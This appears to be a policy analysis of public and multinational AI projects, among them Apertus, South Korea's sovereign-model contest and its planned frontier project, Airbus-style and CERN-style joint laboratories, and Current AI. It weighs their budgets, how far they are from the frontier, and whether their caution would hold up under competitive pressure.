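*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that a language specialist at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was around two years behind the best American models when it came out. A two-year gap is about 28 points on Epoch AI's scale, and to close it within two years Apertus would have to improve twice as fast as the frontier. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can understand images and reasons better, but Artificialy still finds it weaker than other open-weight models at acting as an agent. Imanol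 Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

South Korea wanted to compete, and in June 2025 its government announced a contest to build a Korean model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. It chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and planned to drop the weakest about every six months. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total budget at about $350 million.

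By August 2026 the best Korean model was Motif 3, which scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, while the leading American models scored 61 to 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif 3 therefore reached about three quarters of their score instead of 95 percent. The result was still remarkable because Motif Technologies has fewer than 30 people and, Kan and colleagues estimate, spent about $15 million on computing power, including experiments, to train the best open model from outside China. Motif 3 also scored slightly higher than Meta's Muse Wonder did in November, though Artificial Analysis may have revised its tests in between.

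The government then eliminated Motif. Motif came first on the benchmarks, which counted for 40 percent of the marks, but last on the expert reviews (35 percent) and user tests (25 percent). The three remaining teams are LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Upstage's model was 10 points behind Motif's on the index.

The ministry has since decided that sharing out chips among competitors won't close the gap. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes a second programme, in which the state will invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) and participating companies must match that amount. Of the state's money, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data. That is about $290,000 a chip, so it presumably also covers much of the surrounding equipment. The government planned to choose a lead developer by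 tender after the National Assembly's budget vote in December, perhaps as early as February 2027, with work starting in March, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

Even this project aims only to match China's best models. The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, named that target in an interview published by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, and called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. If Korea meets the target and Chinese developers stay as close to the leaders as they are now, Korea will be a few months behind the frontier.

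### A laboratory shared by several countries

Tan and colleagues think countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan will keep failing if each builds its own model. They compare AI to the aircraft industry in the 1960s, when no European manufacturer was big enough to challenge Boeing. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, created Airbus, paid for its early development and divided the work, with wings from Britain and tail sections from Spain.

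The proposed "Public AI Company" would do the most expensive part of training jointly and sell its models through a single service. Each country would then adapt the models to its languages and run them in its own data centres. The company could begin with two laboratories and a ten-person team working for three months on existing open models, with computing power that would cost about $150,000. A leading model, priced at $2 billion in 2025, would come later, once the company had customers.

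Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, report that a cross-border prototype works. Over the next 36 months, they want a small group of countries to try shared AI in energy trading, valuing nature and watching for biological threats. These uses are all far easier than building a frontier model. A trial of this size can show whether laboratories in different countries can work together, but it provides little evidence about whether they could reach the frontier.

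Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run together near Geneva. A "CERN for AI" would be a research institute that would not need to sell anything. Tan and colleagues expect it to produce public value but not competitive models, since it would have little reason to make a good product and little access to capital. One version, the AI Safety Project described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024), would not try to compete. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so that they could work on reducing the risks, but it would depend on the companies for access to those models.

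The most optimistic plan is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which holds that a partnership of "bridge powers", countries outside the American and Chinese blocs, can feasibly produce frontier models. The Paris Peace Forum, which also published the plan, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. All possible members, including the EU, therefore share the remaining 10 percent. American computing power is split among several companies and much of it serves customers, so a project with the whole 10 percent could match one of those companies. But universities, businesses and governments already use that computing power.

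The blueprint proposes a better way to keep such a project careful, which is for the partnership to specialise in reliable AI for industries that cannot tolerate errors. If those customers pay for reliability, caution brings in revenue and doesn't depend entirely on governments' goodwill.

Leicht estimates that doing this properly would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. That includes $275 billion to $300 billion for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and their data centres, and about $65 billion for staff. Another $80 billion would maintain voters' support through cheaper electricity and direct payments, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes". He admits that his figures could be off by a lot. He thinks a project with that much money might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch, but he doesn't expect any group of governments to pay for it.

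### Non-profits that publish their work

Current AI, a non-profit founded at a summit in Paris in early 2025, wants to build a "public option" for AI that anyone can use for free. The French government gave it €100 million, and the other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google DeepMind. None of the funders expects a financial return. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they have committed more than $400 million in all and that the organisation hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

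Current AI's first product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that it and its partners built in seven weeks from open-source parts. The chatbot is designed not to pass as human or prolong conversations, and users can delete their data with one click. It runs on the Swiss model Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, so it is about as far from the frontier as Apertus is. Using Apertus saved Current AI the cost of training a model. It also made Current AI a counterweight that DeepMind can help fund with little risk to its own business.

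The American non-profit Ai2 trains its own models and publishes them with their data, methods and intermediate versions. It argues that closed developers spend much of their computing power on experiments whose results they keep private, and that publishing results saves others from repeating the work. If five groups each needed the same $10 million set of experiments, publishing one set would save the other four $40 million in total, though some of that saving would go to companies racing to develop AI.

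### What the budgets would buy

At full delivery, Anthropic's computing power from SpaceX costs $3.1 billion a month, or a little over $100 million a day. At that price, the money behind each public project would last:

| Budget | Amount | Time at Anthropic's SpaceX price |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for Motif 3 | $15 million | 3½ hours |
| South Korea's contest | $350 million | 3½ days |
| Current AI, committed | $400 million | 4 days |
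| Current AI, five-year goal | $2.5 billion | 24 days |
| South Korea's frontier project, state money only | $3.5 billion | 34 days |
| The same with matching private money | $7 billion | 68 days |
| Leicht's joint project | $500 billion | 13 years |

The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic has to serve customers, while a public project can spend nearly everything on research. Motif 3 also suggests that a developer shouldn't be judged by its budget alone. But no developer with a budget like Motif's has come near the top scores, and SpaceX is only one of Anthropic's suppliers.

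### Balance without a race

None of these projects meets all the conditions for balancing the private leaders without racing them.

| Project | Close enough to the frontier? | Would its caution survive pressure to win? | Does it leave careful developers their resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | No | Probably, since nobody expects it to win | Yes |
| South Korea's frontier project | Only if it meets its target | Doubtful | Mostly |
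| Airbus for AI | Not at the size proposed for its start | Doubtful, since it must sell | Mostly |
| CERN-style safety project | Only through access to companies' models | Probably | Depends on whom it hires |
| Leicht's joint project | Yes, if it works | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Current AI | No | Probably | Yes |

Private developers can ignore most of the projects that could keep to a cautious mandate. A project they couldn't ignore would cost billions, and governments usually justify spending that much on a model by arguing that the country will be in danger without one. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become "far wider than it is today" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). His ministry calls the planned model a strategic asset. A minister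 who has argued this will find it hard to delay the model for another six months of tests while China releases one.

South Korea could still make caution a condition of the project. In October the ministry had not settled the tender's terms, and because the state is buying shares instead of giving grants, it could insist on a say in when the developer releases a model. So far, the state has presented the shares as a way for the public to earn a return.

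Tan and colleagues want the long-term success of Airbus for AI to depend on competing with ChatGPT and Claude, and want its managers to follow customers' needs rather than seek political favour. That is a sensible way to make a good product, but the commercial pressure would give the company much the same reasons to hurry as its private rivals.

The existing projects' use of chips and money does little harm. Apertus runs on a public supercomputer, so it competes for chips with other Swiss scientists rather than with Anthropic or Google. The Korean government's $3.5 billion is about half a percent of what the five largest American technology companies expected to invest in 2026. That is too little to slow those companies down by taking chips, or to speed up the industry much by adding money.

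Leicht's project would hire about 3,000 technical staff, most of them from the frontier developers. This could make those developers less careful, because the people most willing to leave for a public mission may be the ones who made their employers careful, as Anthropic's founders may have done at OpenAI.

### Duplication, delay and rivalry

South Korea now has two programmes, and critics see little need for both. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. Another academic warns against paying twice for the same data. Bae replies that many industries need a cheap, fast or secure model more than a huge one. This is true, but those industries could also adapt an open model that somebody else has already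 paid for.

Public projects also make decisions slowly in a fast-moving field. South Korea set its 95 percent target in 2025, when the best models were much weaker. The government also disqualified Naver, one of the country's best-known developers, for using image and sound components from a Chinese model, although according to Kan and colleagues it had not made clear beforehand what was allowed. A project with several governments would probably be slower still. If the partners took 18 months to agree on a budget and a site, the frontier would rise by 21 points at the usual rate measured by Epoch.

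Tan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements among EU members delayed the Galileo satellite navigation system and that unsteady funding held up ITER, the international fusion reactor. They recommend against permanent national quotas, so that a country does not keep work it does badly, and recommend planning in advance how to close the company if it fails. Governments may find a closure plan hard to accept when they have just told voters that the project is vital.

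A joint laboratory could also worsen rivalry between countries. Leicht expects the United States to resist it, perhaps by stopping chip sales or by offering individual members a better deal if they leave. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He proposes that members threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American developers need. That might keep chips available to the project, but the project would then begin by confronting the country whose developers it hoped would race less. However, a joint laboratory could make a later agreement on slowing down easier to reach, because ten countries sharing one laboratory would be a single party to the agreement instead of ten.

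The last objection is that methods will leak. A joint project would have many sites and owners, and much of its staff would arrive with other companies' secrets. Leicht describes hiring from the leading developers as "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and counts it as an advantage. Projects that publish everything give their methods to careful and careless developers alike. This would matter a great deal if one of these projects reached the frontier, but it matters little while they are two years behind, because the leaders have nothing to learn from them and others can get better models elsewhere.

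### What a project behind the frontier can do

Leicht thinks a public project that builds second-tier models is pointless as a safeguard, because a weaker model won't protect anyone if the United States withholds its strongest ones, and importing American models is cheaper if it doesn't. But many cases fall between these two. If a country loses access for a few months, as happened with Fable 5, an older model can keep its offices running in the meantime.

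A weaker national model can also help a government bargain with an American developer. Suppose the American model is worth $100 million a year to the government, and its own is worth $60 million after running costs. The developer can then charge at most $40 million instead of $100 million. But free Chinese models give the government much the same advantage, and if it could use one worth $70 million, its own model would add nothing. A national model therefore helps in negotiations mainly where security rules or licences exclude the Chinese ones. Kan and colleagues note that open licences are getting stricter, and that Moonshot already requires larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to negotiate separate terms.

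The open tools are already useful. People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, and Ibrahim reports at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate confidential documents, and EPFL researchers use it as one basis for medical models. But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus, did not yet think it was ready for its clients.

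Such projects also train people, but may not keep them. An industry official told Nam that the Korean contest had enlarged the country's pool of talent. Kan and colleagues fear that, without public support, Motif will have to leave Korea to find money and chips. In Finland, Silo AI used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. If the leading AI companies hire the people a public project has trained, the project will have strengthened, at public expense, the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

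With a fully open model, safety researchers can look up the training data and test whether a behaviour came from it, which no frontier developer lets them do. AI Singapore chose Apertus for one version of its own model partly because it wanted to know exactly which data Apertus was trained on. Tracing a behaviour to training data doesn't require a leading model or a company's permission. But some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, and independent researchers still need access from the leading developers to study those.
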